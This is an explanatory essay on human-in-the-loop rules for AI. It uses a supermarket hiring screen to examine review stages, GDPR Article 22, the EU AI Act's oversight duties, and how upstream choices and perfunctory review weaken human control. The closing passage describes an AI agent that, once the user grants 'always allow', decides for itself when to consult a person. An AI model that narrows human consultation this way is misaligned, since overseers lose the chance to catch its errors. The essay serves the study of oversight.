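# Human-in-the-loop requirements: when humans are brought into AI systems, and at whose discretion

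## What is a human-in-the-loop requirement, and where did it come from?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a law, official guideline or company policy that permits some use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system only if a person takes part in the decision. For example, a court may consult software that scores a defendant's risk of rearrest, provided that a judge still sets the sentence. The reviewer is the person who checks the system's output, before or after it takes effect.

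People who write about these rules usually distinguish three positions for the human. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, set them out for robotic weapons. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out* of the loop, it selects targets and fires without human input.

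The same positions exist in an office. Suppose a supermarket chain receives several thousand job applications a month. It buys a hiring screen, software that scores each application from 0 to 100, and rejects everyone who scores below 60. If no rejection goes out until a recruiter confirms it, the recruiter is in the loop. If each rejection goes out at midnight unless the recruiter pulls it from the queue, the recruiter is on the loop. If rejections go out and nobody reviews them, the human is out of the loop.

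The recruiter's display might look much the same in the first two cases. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that "in" and "on" are poor words for a causal difference. A person in the loop is *constitutive*, meaning the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is *corrective*, meaning the process produces a decision by default, which the person can prevent, change or override. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. The difference shows when the person is absent. If no recruiter confirms rejections, applicants hear nothing, but if no recruiter watches the midnight queue, everyone below 60 gets a rejection.

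On an influential scale of automation from 2000, the move from human approval to human veto is just one more step. At level five the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see a change in the kind of role the human has between these two levels.

Their taxonomy describes a person's position but not how effective the person is in it. A recruiter who confirms every rejection without reading it is still in the loop, because no rejection goes out without that confirmation. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone prepared and positioned to monitor a system and reduce its risks. They think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it. A person's position can also vary by decision. The driver of a partly automated car can be in the loop for lane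 changes, which the driver must confirm, and on the loop for the route, which the car chooses unless the driver objects.

Specialists disagree about what counts as in the loop. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify arrangements by how much a person can contribute to the result. A driver might accept or reject a single route from a route planner, pick one of several, or work through the options with it from the start. They class the accept-or-reject arrangement as on the loop, since the person can only stop the process. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as in the loop, however routine. A recruiter who may only confirm or block a rejection is therefore on the loop for Chiodo, Müller and colleagues but in the loop for Baum and Laux. Baum and Laux's causal definition is easier to apply to a rule, because it depends only on whether the decision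 needs the person.

### Three histories of one phrase

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A control system compares where a vehicle is with where it should be, turns the difference into a correction, and measures again. "Man in theLoop" (Smith, 1967), a volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* written for NASA, covers the pilot's place in that loop. Early aircraft needed a pilot to keep them stable. Autopilots later took over that task, and the pilot became what Smith called a "systems manager". Engineers also modelled the pilot as a component of the system, with a reaction delay of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

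Smith also argued that a pilot on standby to interrupt an automatic system must follow it actively the whole time, so designers might as well make the pilot an essential part of it. In the terms Baum and Laux used almost sixty years later, Smith was arguing for gates over switches.

Much automation instead moved the human outside the control loop. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of "human supervisory control", in which operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop.

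Military writers adopted the "in the loop" vocabulary to describe decisions to use force. Human Rights Watch quoted a US Air Force forecast that humans would increasingly be "'on the loop'—monitoring the execution of certain decisions". It also described a US Army system for shooting down incoming rockets and mortars, which an operator has about half a second to override. It cited the military analyst Peter W. Singer, who observed that humans take part in such a system mainly through its initial programming. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person on the loop had only very limited supervision over it.

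Official terms did not match these labels neatly. In a review of US policy on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the Pentagon used "autonomous weapon system" both for weapons with a supervisor and for weapons without one. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described a continuing lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

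Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), accuse policymakers of adopting "on the loop" to distance humans from the systems. The Air Force forecast fits the shift they describe but is weak evidence of a motive. They also say that "in the loop" first meant a human who could halt a system. Smith's pilot did more than that, and by Baum and Laux's test a person who can only halt a running system is on the loop rather than in it.

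In machine learning, the phrase refers to people supplying the material a model learns from, which has little to do with supervision. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) observes that this tradition typically treats humans as "data-labeling oracles" or as sources of domain knowledge. In active learning, the software selects the examples the model is least certain about, and people label them. *Society-in-the-Loop* points out that anyone who marks an email as spam may be doing this work for a mail filter. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) reviews ways to involve people at every step of a model's development. A vendor of hiring software could therefore truthfully advertise "humans in the loop" because it pays annotators, even if they never see a job applicant.

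Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accept that training of this kind is a loop, but say nobody designed it to provide oversight. They object to applying the metaphor to systems already in use. In a control loop, information travels one way and instructions travel back, but a rejected applicant's score does not return to anyone. Being "kept in the loop" by a colleague only means being told things, so the phrase can suggest that a person has control when they only have information. This is a stronger objection to the word than to the rule, since a legislator can require a person's approval without mentioning loops.

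All three meanings can now apply to the user of an AI agent, which carries out many steps of a task on the user's behalf. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a user who must prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as with weapons. The user's responses can also become training data.

### The life of an AI product

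Two organisations usually make the series of decisions needed before an AI product is used on anyone: the *provider*, which builds the system or has it built, and the *deployer*, which uses it on people. For the hiring screen, the provider is a software vendor and the deployer is the supermarket chain. The stages might run as follows.

| Stage | What happens with the hiring screen | Who is present |
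|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The chain decides to favour applicants likely to stay at least a year | Personnel director, senior managers, the vendor's sales staff |
| Data | The vendor gathers records of past employees and has old applications labelled | Data engineers, annotators |
| Training | The vendor fits a model to those records | Machine-learning engineers |
| Testing | The vendor measures errors and compares results between groups of applicants | The vendor's testers, perhaps an outside auditor |
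| Threshold | The chain sets the cut-off at 60 | Personnel director, the vendor's consultant |
| Deployment | The chain connects the screen to its job site and writes instructions for recruiters | IT staff, lawyers, recruitment managers |
| Individual decision | An application scores 57, and a recruiter confirms or stops the rejection | The recruiter |
| Appeal | The applicant asks for another look | The applicant, a second recruiter or a manager |

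Every decision up to and including deployment is an *upstream choice*. *Late review* happens after the screen has produced its score, when the purpose, data and threshold are already fixed. People make decisions at every stage, so the practical question for any human-in-the-loop requirement is which decisions it covers.

Some of the others can be on the loop too. Baum and Laux note that a deployer has its own cycle of setting up, using and inspecting a system, within the longer period for which the provider remains responsible. A manager who reads the rejection logs every Friday and has the settings changed corrects the system after a delay. A personnel director who sets the cut-off, and revises it in light of the results, corrects the system in advance. Both can influence later decisions, but in the midnight version of the screen, only the recruiter watching the queue can stop the rejection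 of the applicant with 57 before it goes out.

### What the rules require

The best-known survey of such rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan. Green looked for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and followed up academic work and news stories on AI regulation. He also searched for documents from the vendors and managers of two controversial kinds of tool: risk assessments in US criminal justice, and a screening tool that helps Allegheny County decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. He kept the 41 documents that discussed how people should use or oversee algorithms, and sorted them by their central principle.

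Twenty of the 41 laws and bills restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Their model is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 22 limits significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". By Green's count, twelve of these also let the affected person ask for a human to look at the decision afterwards.

Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS risk score for criminal courts, advised in its guide that staff should "use their professional judgment and override the computed risk as appropriate".

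Seven of the policies call for "meaningful" human input. A Washington State law on facial recognition, for instance, requires that high-impact government decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". None of the seven defines the word precisely, but Green found three ideas in them: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm's output.

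The counts describe the documents Green collected and do not measure how common each approach is worldwide. Eleven of the twenty "solely" documents come from a single European reform, as they are the GDPR, the EU's companion directive on law enforcement, or national laws connected with them. Ten of the fourteen "discretion" documents are included because Green chose to look at two disputed kinds of tool. He also limited "human oversight" to judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. In the hiring screen, that is the recruiter's stage, so the survey does not measure how often governments also place people at earlier stages.

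The documents also differ in legal force. A *principle* states an aim and obliges nobody. In 2019, for example, an expert group appointed by the European Commission listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. *Official guidance* explains how a public body reads the law or wants organisations to behave. In joint guidance on the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Ignoring guidance is not in itself illegal, but an organisation that does so may be breaking the law that the guidance explains. A *binding duty* is one that a court or other authority can hold an organisation to. Canada's government, for example, requires its federal agencies to leave the final decision to a human when an automated system's likely impact is high.

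Green's own grouping is slightly different, with 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about the two kinds of tool. The 23 include proposals, such as a bill from one US senator and the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. The EU has since enacted the Act, with a duty of human oversight in Article 14. The ten documents range from vendors' manuals, which are not law, to rulings by two state supreme courts.

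In Green's collection, all twenty "solely" documents are laws or bills, while five of the seven "meaningful" ones are guidance. So the most demanding language in the collection appeared mostly in the documents with the least legal force.

### Why lawmakers like it

Officials such as judges, social workers and benefits staff are supposed to treat like cases alike, which calls for fixed rules, and also to respond to each person's circumstances, which calls for discretion. These two duties have long conflicted. An algorithm offers consistency. Two recruiters may judge the same application differently, for example, whereas a hiring algorithm will give it the same score each time. But the algorithm may also mark an applicant down for three years out of work, while a recruiter can read that the applicant spent them caring for a parent. As Green explains, a human-in-the-loop requirement appears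 to give lawmakers the accuracy and consistency of the algorithm together with attention to the individual case.

Requiring a human is also politically convenient. Protesters against government algorithms have carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms", while agencies want the savings and the better predictions. The requirement lets a government adopt the system and still respond to the protesters. *Society-in-the-Loop* adds an argument based on accountability, that a person who stands to bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it.

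Critics say that human-in-the-loop requirements bring people in too late, after others have decided what the system is for and how it works. They also say that the requirements cannot be enforced, because they don't define what counts as taking part, and that a review at the end cannot supply the moral judgement people wanted a human to provide.

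## At what stage is the human brought in, and what has been settled by then?

By the time the recruiter at the supermarket chain opens an application that scored 57, several earlier choices have narrowed what the recruiter can do. The score favours people likely to stay at least a year, so a recruiter who thinks this applicant would be an excellent cashier for eight months is judging something the score does not measure. An applicant unlike the past employees in the vendor's records may score badly for that reason alone. The cut-off of 60 also reflects a view, perhaps one that nobody discussed, on whether it is worse to turn away a suitable person or to interview an unsuitable one.

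A human-in-the-loop requirement normally applies to the recruiter's step, so the chain can fully comply without any of those choices changing. The recruiter may save the applicant with 57, but the next applicant with the same history will also get 57. How serious this is depends on how much the earlier choices settle and whether a person at the end can do anything that the people at the start could not.

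### The people outside a narrow loop

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the US law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price define a human in the loop as someone involved in "a single, particular decision" made together with an algorithm. They chose this definition because it matches how most lawmakers seem to think, but they argue that it misleads. One of their examples is the GDPR, which provides for a human to take part when an organisation uses the algorithm, not when somebody designs or trains it.

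On their account, no machine decides anything independently. People choose the design, select the data, pose the question, act on the answer and evaluate the results. "It's humans all the way down," they write. A definition that mentions only the last of these people leaves the others in "the unregulated background".

An example from Jones's *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015) shows how much depends on the way a rule describes the task. Elevators once had human operators. If an elevator's task is to travel to the requested floor, the human left the loop when the operators did. If the task includes deciding when and where to travel, the passenger is still in the loop, making decisions that the machine carries out. A law requiring a human in the loop would bring back the operators under the first description but change nothing under the second.

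A lawyer for the supermarket chain could use the same flexibility to define the task as choosing interviewees from a shortlist, which a recruiter does. If the task is instead to choose them from everyone who applied, software does most of it alone.

A wider definition of the human in the loop includes many more people. For a self-driving truck, Crootof and colleagues list the engineers who set its confidence thresholds and risk tolerances, the insurers who judge it safer than a human driver in some conditions, and the employers who order drivers to use it. They also include the inspectors who study crashes, the city officials who design streets, and the former drivers who form a union. A regulator could place duties on many of these people.

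A regulator who notices only the final person in the process will tend to regulate that person, whose influence depends on their own abilities, their resources and what the system lets them do. Crootof and colleagues point to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which said in 2018 that a definition of autonomous weapons should focus on selecting and attacking targets. That definition leaves out the people who build and train software that only recommends targets, although their work can also get people killed.

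Crootof and colleagues add that a narrow rule lets policymakers appear to act while they neglect more useful measures. A legislature can require a recruiter's approval and announce that humans remain in charge, yet impose no duty on whoever set the cut-off. Such a rule can have this effect even if every legislator is sincere.

But if the definition were widened to include designers, every system would comply, because every system has designers. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addressed this problem in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report on automated recruitment. The ICO noted that hiring managers and psychologists often help design the models that score applicants. It concluded that their work alone does not make the resulting decisions human ones, because design happens long before any decision about a real person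 and cannot alter a specific outcome. Crootof and colleagues would not object, since they want regulators to give upstream people their own duties, as part of rules for the whole human-machine system. They concede that a narrow focus is sometimes useful, if lawmakers adopt it knowingly.

### How an early step limits a later decision

The US nonprofit Upturn (2018) described hiring as "a series of smaller, sequential decisions". Software may make some of them and people others. Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits solely automated decisions, is easiest to apply when there is only one decision. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines how Article 22 applies when there are several, an arrangement it calls multi-stage profiling. The paper identifies five complications, all of which could arise with the hiring screen.

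Most directly, an automated step can rule out outcomes before any human is involved. Suppose an automated screen sends a shortlist to a recruiter, who then chooses freely from it. The employer can truthfully say that a human picks the interviewees, but everyone left off the list has already been rejected. The ICO describes this arrangement in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), where an application that scores below a set threshold may fail "before a human recruiter can review it".

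Even if the recruiter receives every application, earlier processing can affect the choice. Article 22 concentrates on the last decision in a chain and does not address how earlier ones shape the options presented to the person who makes it. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing Binns and Veale's article for Jotwell, thought this was perhaps their most significant point. Her example is software that infers how much someone is willing to pay, which may inform human decisions on insurance, housing, credit or recruitment. Because a human makes the final decision, Article 22's protection does not apply.

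A process can also include real human judgement for most people and none for some. The ICO found this among employers. In one of its case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all of them, but reads the green candidates carefully, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. Its evidence came from over 30 employers who volunteered to talk to it between March 2025 and January 2026, so it cannot show how common this practice is across the economy.

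The law's wording also leaves unclear which step in a chain is "the decision", and whether a step counts as significant whenever it could have shut somebody out or only if it did. The second question matters to an applicant whom the screen let through. Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could settle all this with clear, fair and consistent interpretations.

Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, proposed reading "decision" broadly enough to cover a score or recommendation that leads to a particular result. They noted that, under the GDPR's preamble, a decision "may include a measure", and thought it absurd that a human's inconsequential involvement should lift the restriction on solely automated decisions. They acknowledged the objection that a broad reading leaves the word "solely" with little effect. The EU's Court of Justice has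 since taken a similar approach to credit scores that play a "determining role" in a lender's decision.

Some early filters don't count as automated decisions even on a broad reading of the term. Employers told the ICO about "kill questions", which applicants answer yes or no at the start, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK or a required skill. In *Key findings*, another chapter of the same report, the ICO says the outcome of such a question is not a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anybody. This reasoning is sensible for the right to work, but employers choose which skills to require, and an applicant who lacks one is rejected before any of the protections for automated decisions apply.

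*When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a case of multi-stage profiling in the British visa system. From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three levels of risk, partly by nationality, and officials gave applications more or less scrutiny according to the level. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That could be true without answering the complaint, since officials told to look harder at some nationalities will probably find more reasons to refuse them. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

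Designers can also arrange the stages in the applicant's favour. Palmiotto describes the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need visas. If the automated checks find nothing, the system issues the authorisation. If they produce a hit, a national official must process the application by hand, so no traveller is refused without a human decision. The official knows from the start that the software flagged the applicant. But human review still happens where a mistake would hurt the applicant most, whereas in automated shortlisting the software screens people out before a human sees their applications.

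### A perfect reviewer and 10,000 applicants

Some invented figures show how much a shortlist can settle. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the supermarket chain and 1,000 of them are suitable. The screen, with its cut-off at 60, passes 500 people, 300 of them suitable. A recruiter reads all 500 applications and judges each one correctly.

The recruiter removes the 200 unsuitable people whom the screen wrongly passed. This raises *precision*, the share of people on the list who are suitable, from 60% to 100%. But the recruiter never sees the 700 suitable people the screen rejected, so *recall*, the share of suitable applicants who get through, stays at 30% however careful, well trained or independent the recruiter is.

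The personnel director can raise it by moving the cut-off. The table gives possible results for the same screen and applicants, assuming the recruiter spends five minutes on each application.

| Cut-off | Applicants passed | Suitable people among them | Unsuitable people for the recruiter to remove | Suitable people rejected unseen | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 850 | 17 hours |
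| 60 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 700 | 42 hours |
| 45 | 2,000 | 700 | 1,300 | 300 | 167 hours |
| None | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 833 hours |

Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 45 sends the recruiter 400 more suitable applicants but adds 125 hours of reading. It doesn't make the screen any better at telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones, which would take better data or a better model. The director has only exchanged one kind of error for another, and has decided how much work the human in the loop will do.

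The chain may have little reason to care about the 700 suitable applicants left off the shortlist. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles, and such a company can fill every post from the 300 suitable people on the shortlist. At least 900 suitable people will be disappointed whatever the cut-off, so it matters more who they are. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 suitable applicants have taken long breaks from work, and the screen passes only 20 of them (10%) but 280 of the other 800 (35%). Then one in 15 of the suitable people on the shortlist has taken a long break, compared with one in five of all suitable applicants. The recruiter could not learn of this difference from the shortlist.

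Part of this problem comes from which applications the recruiter receives and has little to do with timing. If the recruiter also read a random 200 of the 9,500 rejected applications, they would find about 15 suitable ones, which should make the director reconsider the cut-off. Even though this check happens after the screen has scored the applications, it can still reveal an earlier error.

Requiring a recruiter to confirm every rejection would go further, but properly reading 9,500 rejected applications would take almost 800 hours, and the chain bought the screen to avoid that work. The ICO found that, among the employers it spoke to, this tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement was most noticeable when they were rejecting people.

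### The case for moving judgement upstream

If the cut-off settles so much, it might make sense to use human judgement when setting it. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, takes this position in two articles, one published by the Modern War Institute at West Point and the other, *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, in *Crisis Response*. He argues that last-minute intervention is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because people there have little time and poor information.

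The *Crisis Response* article imagines software that directs police patrols and, as a series of incidents reveals, sends too many of them to minority neighbourhoods. Dispatchers could overrule it call by call. Santoro thinks this would leave the causes in place, which are the training data, the measures used to stand in for risk, and what the designers told the software to optimise. An override in one neighbourhood also has side effects in others. Santoro wants people to decide beforehand how to balance efficiency, fairness and harm reduction, and calls these policy choices that need democratic accountability.

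In the military example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so soldiers look at how a particular van moves, when it appears and how close it is to known dangers. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier is acting on intuition, under stress and perhaps exhausted, which is a poor basis for a decision to kill. Someone must also weigh missed threats against civilian deaths. Santoro wants that balance set in advance, in line with military doctrine and the rules of engagement, so that it does not depend on who is on duty.

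Santoro is persuasive about the balance of errors. If each recruiter at the supermarket chain applied their own cut-off, identical applicants would get different answers, and nobody would have chosen the overall result.

The argument against overrides is weaker. Engineers can add a cue to a model only if somebody has noticed it and the system can record it. A soldier may know something the model doesn't take into account, such as having just learned from a shopkeeper that a particular van delivers bread. Santoro rejects overrides by an operator who has no more information than the system, which leaves open what to do when the operator has more. Santoro also answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for any model, arguing that a single operator under pressure would hardly do better. That may be true, but it gives no reason to think the model will do well. In a situation nobody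 foresaw, a fixed rule may give the same wrong answer every time. Neither article tests one arrangement against the other.

Santoro still keeps people at the late stage but gives them a different job. Operators would watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong, such as a pattern of attacks that drifts from what its designers expected, and step in if they saw them. Baum and Laux would describe these operators as on the loop. Santoro also reads existing US policy as allowing this arrangement. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify at what stage people must exercise it.

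The philosopher Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, also thinks that people can exercise judgement during a weapon's development, testing or use. Davidovic compares two American systems. With CODE, a project to let one person supervise a group of drones, the operator draws a box for the drones to search, confirms each target they find, and authorises the attack. With Aegis, a ship's defence system that can track and engage over 100 targets at once, the commander chooses in advance how much autonomy to give it against each kind of threat. The commander's judgement therefore governs what Aegis does, even when Aegis makes some of the decisions.

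Davidovic doubts that picking one target differs significantly, in moral terms, from drawing a box and defining the targets inside it, if the information is equally good. On this view, whether to add a human who confirms each target should depend on whether the system then works better. The argument depends heavily on the information being equally good, though. An operator who confirms a target is looking at the scene now, while a definition written that morning relies on the scene staying much as its author expected.

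Davidovic argues that choices made during development also shape the judgment of the person who reviews the machine's output later. Developers test a weapon with trained operators, and if the operators and the machine perform badly together, the developers often change what the operator sees. Davidovic imagines operators in a test who keep distrusting a correct identification because the target stands next to something that looks like a school bus. The developers remove the distracting detail, and the operators start to agree with the machine. Accuracy improves, but if the machine is later wrong about something the tests did not cover, the detail that would have raised a doubt may no longer be on the screen.

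The hiring vendor could do the same by hiding whatever makes recruiters hesitate. Chiodo and colleagues observe that putting a human in the loop involves many technical design decisions, and that the arrangement can fail for reasons outside that human's control. A rule that governs only the reviewer's conduct does not cover these decisions, and the reviewer may not know about them.

### What designers cannot settle in advance

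One argument for bringing the human in late is that, as Jones points out, it is hard to know what a technology can do and how people will use it before it takes hold. Recruitment software is an example. The ICO reports that many vendors did not design or market their suitability scores for making decisions, but that employers appear to use them that way. A vendor could make careful choices for a tool that advises recruiters and still not have planned for an employer who lets it reject people.

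The same problem arises on a smaller scale in individual cases. A designer who learns that the screen marks down people who have cared for a parent can add a question listing reasons for gaps in employment, but the next applicant's reason may not be on the list. Santoro is right that engineers can often model a cue once somebody has recognised it, but that recognition tends to come from a person looking at a case. In Santoro's own policing example, nobody knew about the skewed patrols until the system was in use.

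The people who make upstream choices are also far removed from those affected. The personnel director sets the cut-off before anyone has applied, so no applicant can argue with it at the time. The democratic accountability Santoro calls for would give some recourse to residents who can vote out a city government, but a supermarket's applicants have no vote on its cut-off. Jones, following the scholar of science and technology Sheila Jasanoff, favours consulting ordinary citizens throughout a technology's development and use. That would help with foreseeable groups, such as carers, but it would not let an individual carer explain a gap in their work history.

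Under UK law, as the ICO explains to jobseekers, someone rejected without real human involvement can ask how the employer reached the decision, give their own point of view and have a person look again. This late review gives some of the 700 suitable people who were rejected a second chance, but only if they ask for it. If 5% of the 9,500 rejected applicants asked, and suitable people were no more likely to ask than others, a reviewer who made no mistakes would read another 475 applications and recover 35 suitable people, leaving the other 665 rejected. Lowering the cut-off to 45 would have brought 400 suitable people to the recruiter without any of them having to ask for a review.

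A human brought in late can still be useful, but a rule that requires only final human approval is not enough. Reviewers cannot correct mistakes about applications they never see, and they cannot change the overall balance between wrongful rejections and wasted interviews by deciding one case at a time.

Some legal requirements do apply to the earlier stages. Data protection law requires a legal basis and transparency whenever an organisation processes personal data, whether or not Article 22 applies. The EU's AI Act addresses design decisions by providers and deployers, although *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a decision can still be solely automated after both have met the Act's oversight requirements. The ICO expects employers to test their tools regularly for bias.

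In practice, many of the employers in the ICO's report had standard procedures for candidates to contest a rejection, but many had not fully assessed whether their process was fair. Where an employer had such a procedure but had not done a full assessment, a rejected applicant could have their score reviewed by a person who had no way of knowing whether the scoring was fair in general.

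## Who decides when a human is involved, and who is blamed when it fails?

The recruiter who confirms or stops the rejection of the applicant who scored 57 decides very little about the review. Other people have already decided that a recruiter will look at the application, how long the recruiter can spend on it, and what the screen shows. At the supermarket chain, the main decisions might be divided as follows.

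| Choice | Who makes it | How it can weaken the review |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a human reviews at all | The personnel director, unless a law requires review | Rejections go out unseen |
| Which cases reach the reviewer | The director, through the cut-off, and the vendor, through the default queue | The recruiter sees only applicants who passed |
| How long the reviewer has | The recruitment manager, through staffing and daily targets | The recruiter has 20 seconds per application |
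| What the reviewer sees | The vendor, which designs the display | The recruiter sees the 57 but not what produced it |
| Whether disagreement is costly | The recruitment manager and the vendor | Agreeing takes one click, while overruling takes a written explanation |

The penalty for disagreeing with the software is easy to overlook because nobody has to intend it. If the recruiter overrules a rejection and the applicant quits after a month, the manager can look up who approved the hire. But if the recruiter wrongly confirms a rejection, the applicant goes to work somewhere else and the chain never learns of the mistake, so a recruiter who wants to avoid trouble will agree with the software. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, goes further, saying that AI systems penalise exactly the person who is supposed to override them. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't show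 how often this happens.

Social networks divide up the choices in a similar way. Clyde (2021) points out in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that software first picks out the posts that may break the rules, then determines which to remove at once and which to pass to a content moderator. The moderator works through a set of boxes that match the company's removal policies, under pressure to go faster. Clyde objects that companies expect moderators to take responsibility for decisions without giving them any power.

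Clyde also thinks the shortage of time is inherent, because a company with enough staff to review every decision properly could have had them make the decisions instead. That goes too far, since checking an answer can be much quicker than working one out. But a company that bought software to save labour has an ongoing reason to limit reviewers' time, and it usually sets their targets too.

### How the EU's AI Act divides the choices

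The AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including software for selecting job applicants. The provider gets the first choice of oversight measures. Under the third paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* text, these must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider may build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

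The hiring screen's vendor might build in a lock that holds every rejection until a recruiter confirms it, which Baum and Laux would call a gate. Or it might write in the instructions that the chain should have someone watch the midnight queue and pull out doubtful cases, which they would call a switch. Article 14(3) does not specify which to use. The vendor has to judge which is proportionate before it sells the product, when it does not yet know how busy a customer's recruiters will be.

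The deployer then decides who does the work. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* text, it must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". But the article's next paragraph leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the provider's measures. The Act sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload, and it has no rule on whether the reviewer may also have a hiring target.

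This freedom has some limits. A recruiter who needs a manager's permission for every override arguably lacks "authority", and one with 20 seconds per application arguably lacks "support". But somebody would have to make that argument, and the chain would keep running its reviews in the meantime. McClune complains that nobody says exactly who the human in the loop is. That is half right, because the Act describes the person's qualities but lets the deployer choose the person. McClune describes companies that let senior staff go and then hired them back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. Such a contractor may be very competent, but may also hesitate to tell the client that its new software is wrong for fear of losing the next contract.

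EU law is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

Before any of these choices, a provider can also decide whether its system counts as high-risk, and so whether the Act requires human oversight at all. The European Commission's *Article 6* text exempts a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the four grounds for this exemption: the system may do a narrow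 procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for a later assessment. The provider assesses its own system against these grounds, records the assessment and registers the system in an EU database. After that, neither the provider nor the deployer has any of the Act's high-risk duties for that system, including human oversight.

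Under the draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", or by arguing that the software has little influence on the outcome because a human makes the final decision. The human's role matters only as evidence that the software's own task is narrow or preparatory.

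In the Commission's examples, software that files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could be exempt, provided it does not label any of them as more or less useful. Software that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions could be exempt too, but not software that recommends what to do with a particular claim. The supermarket's hiring screen would not be exempt because it scores people. The Commission does not accept that as a narrow procedural task, and a system that profiles individuals is always high-risk if its use is on the list.

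An employer might, for example, use software to spot recruiters whose decisions depart from the usual pattern. If the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, the European Commission says it is profiling them and cannot be exempt. That matters to a reviewer who disagrees often, because such a tool could show management every disagreement.

The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warned that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. Authorities can examine a provider's classification, order corrections and penalise misclassification, but only after the provider has made its choice. The amendments described in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July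 2026, do not change who makes these decisions.

The provider also defines the system's purpose, and everything else depends on that. In the UK, the ICO found that employers use suitability scores to make decisions even where vendors did not design the scores for that. Article 25 of the AI Act addresses part of this problem by giving a provider's duties to any deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The supermarket chain could therefore become responsible for designing oversight of software it did not build, though it might not notice that the purpose had changed.

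### When the software determines whether to ask

With AI agents, the software itself can affect when it stops to consult a person. Suppose the chain gives its recruiters an agent, and one of them tells it to fill four vacancies at the Leeds store. The agent reads 300 applications, ranks them, and drafts and sends invitations and rejections. Its developer has set it to ask before sending an email, but not before reading or ranking files. After approving a dozen emails, the recruiter ticks "always allow". From then on, the agent asks only when its instructions or training lead it to treat a step as doubtful.

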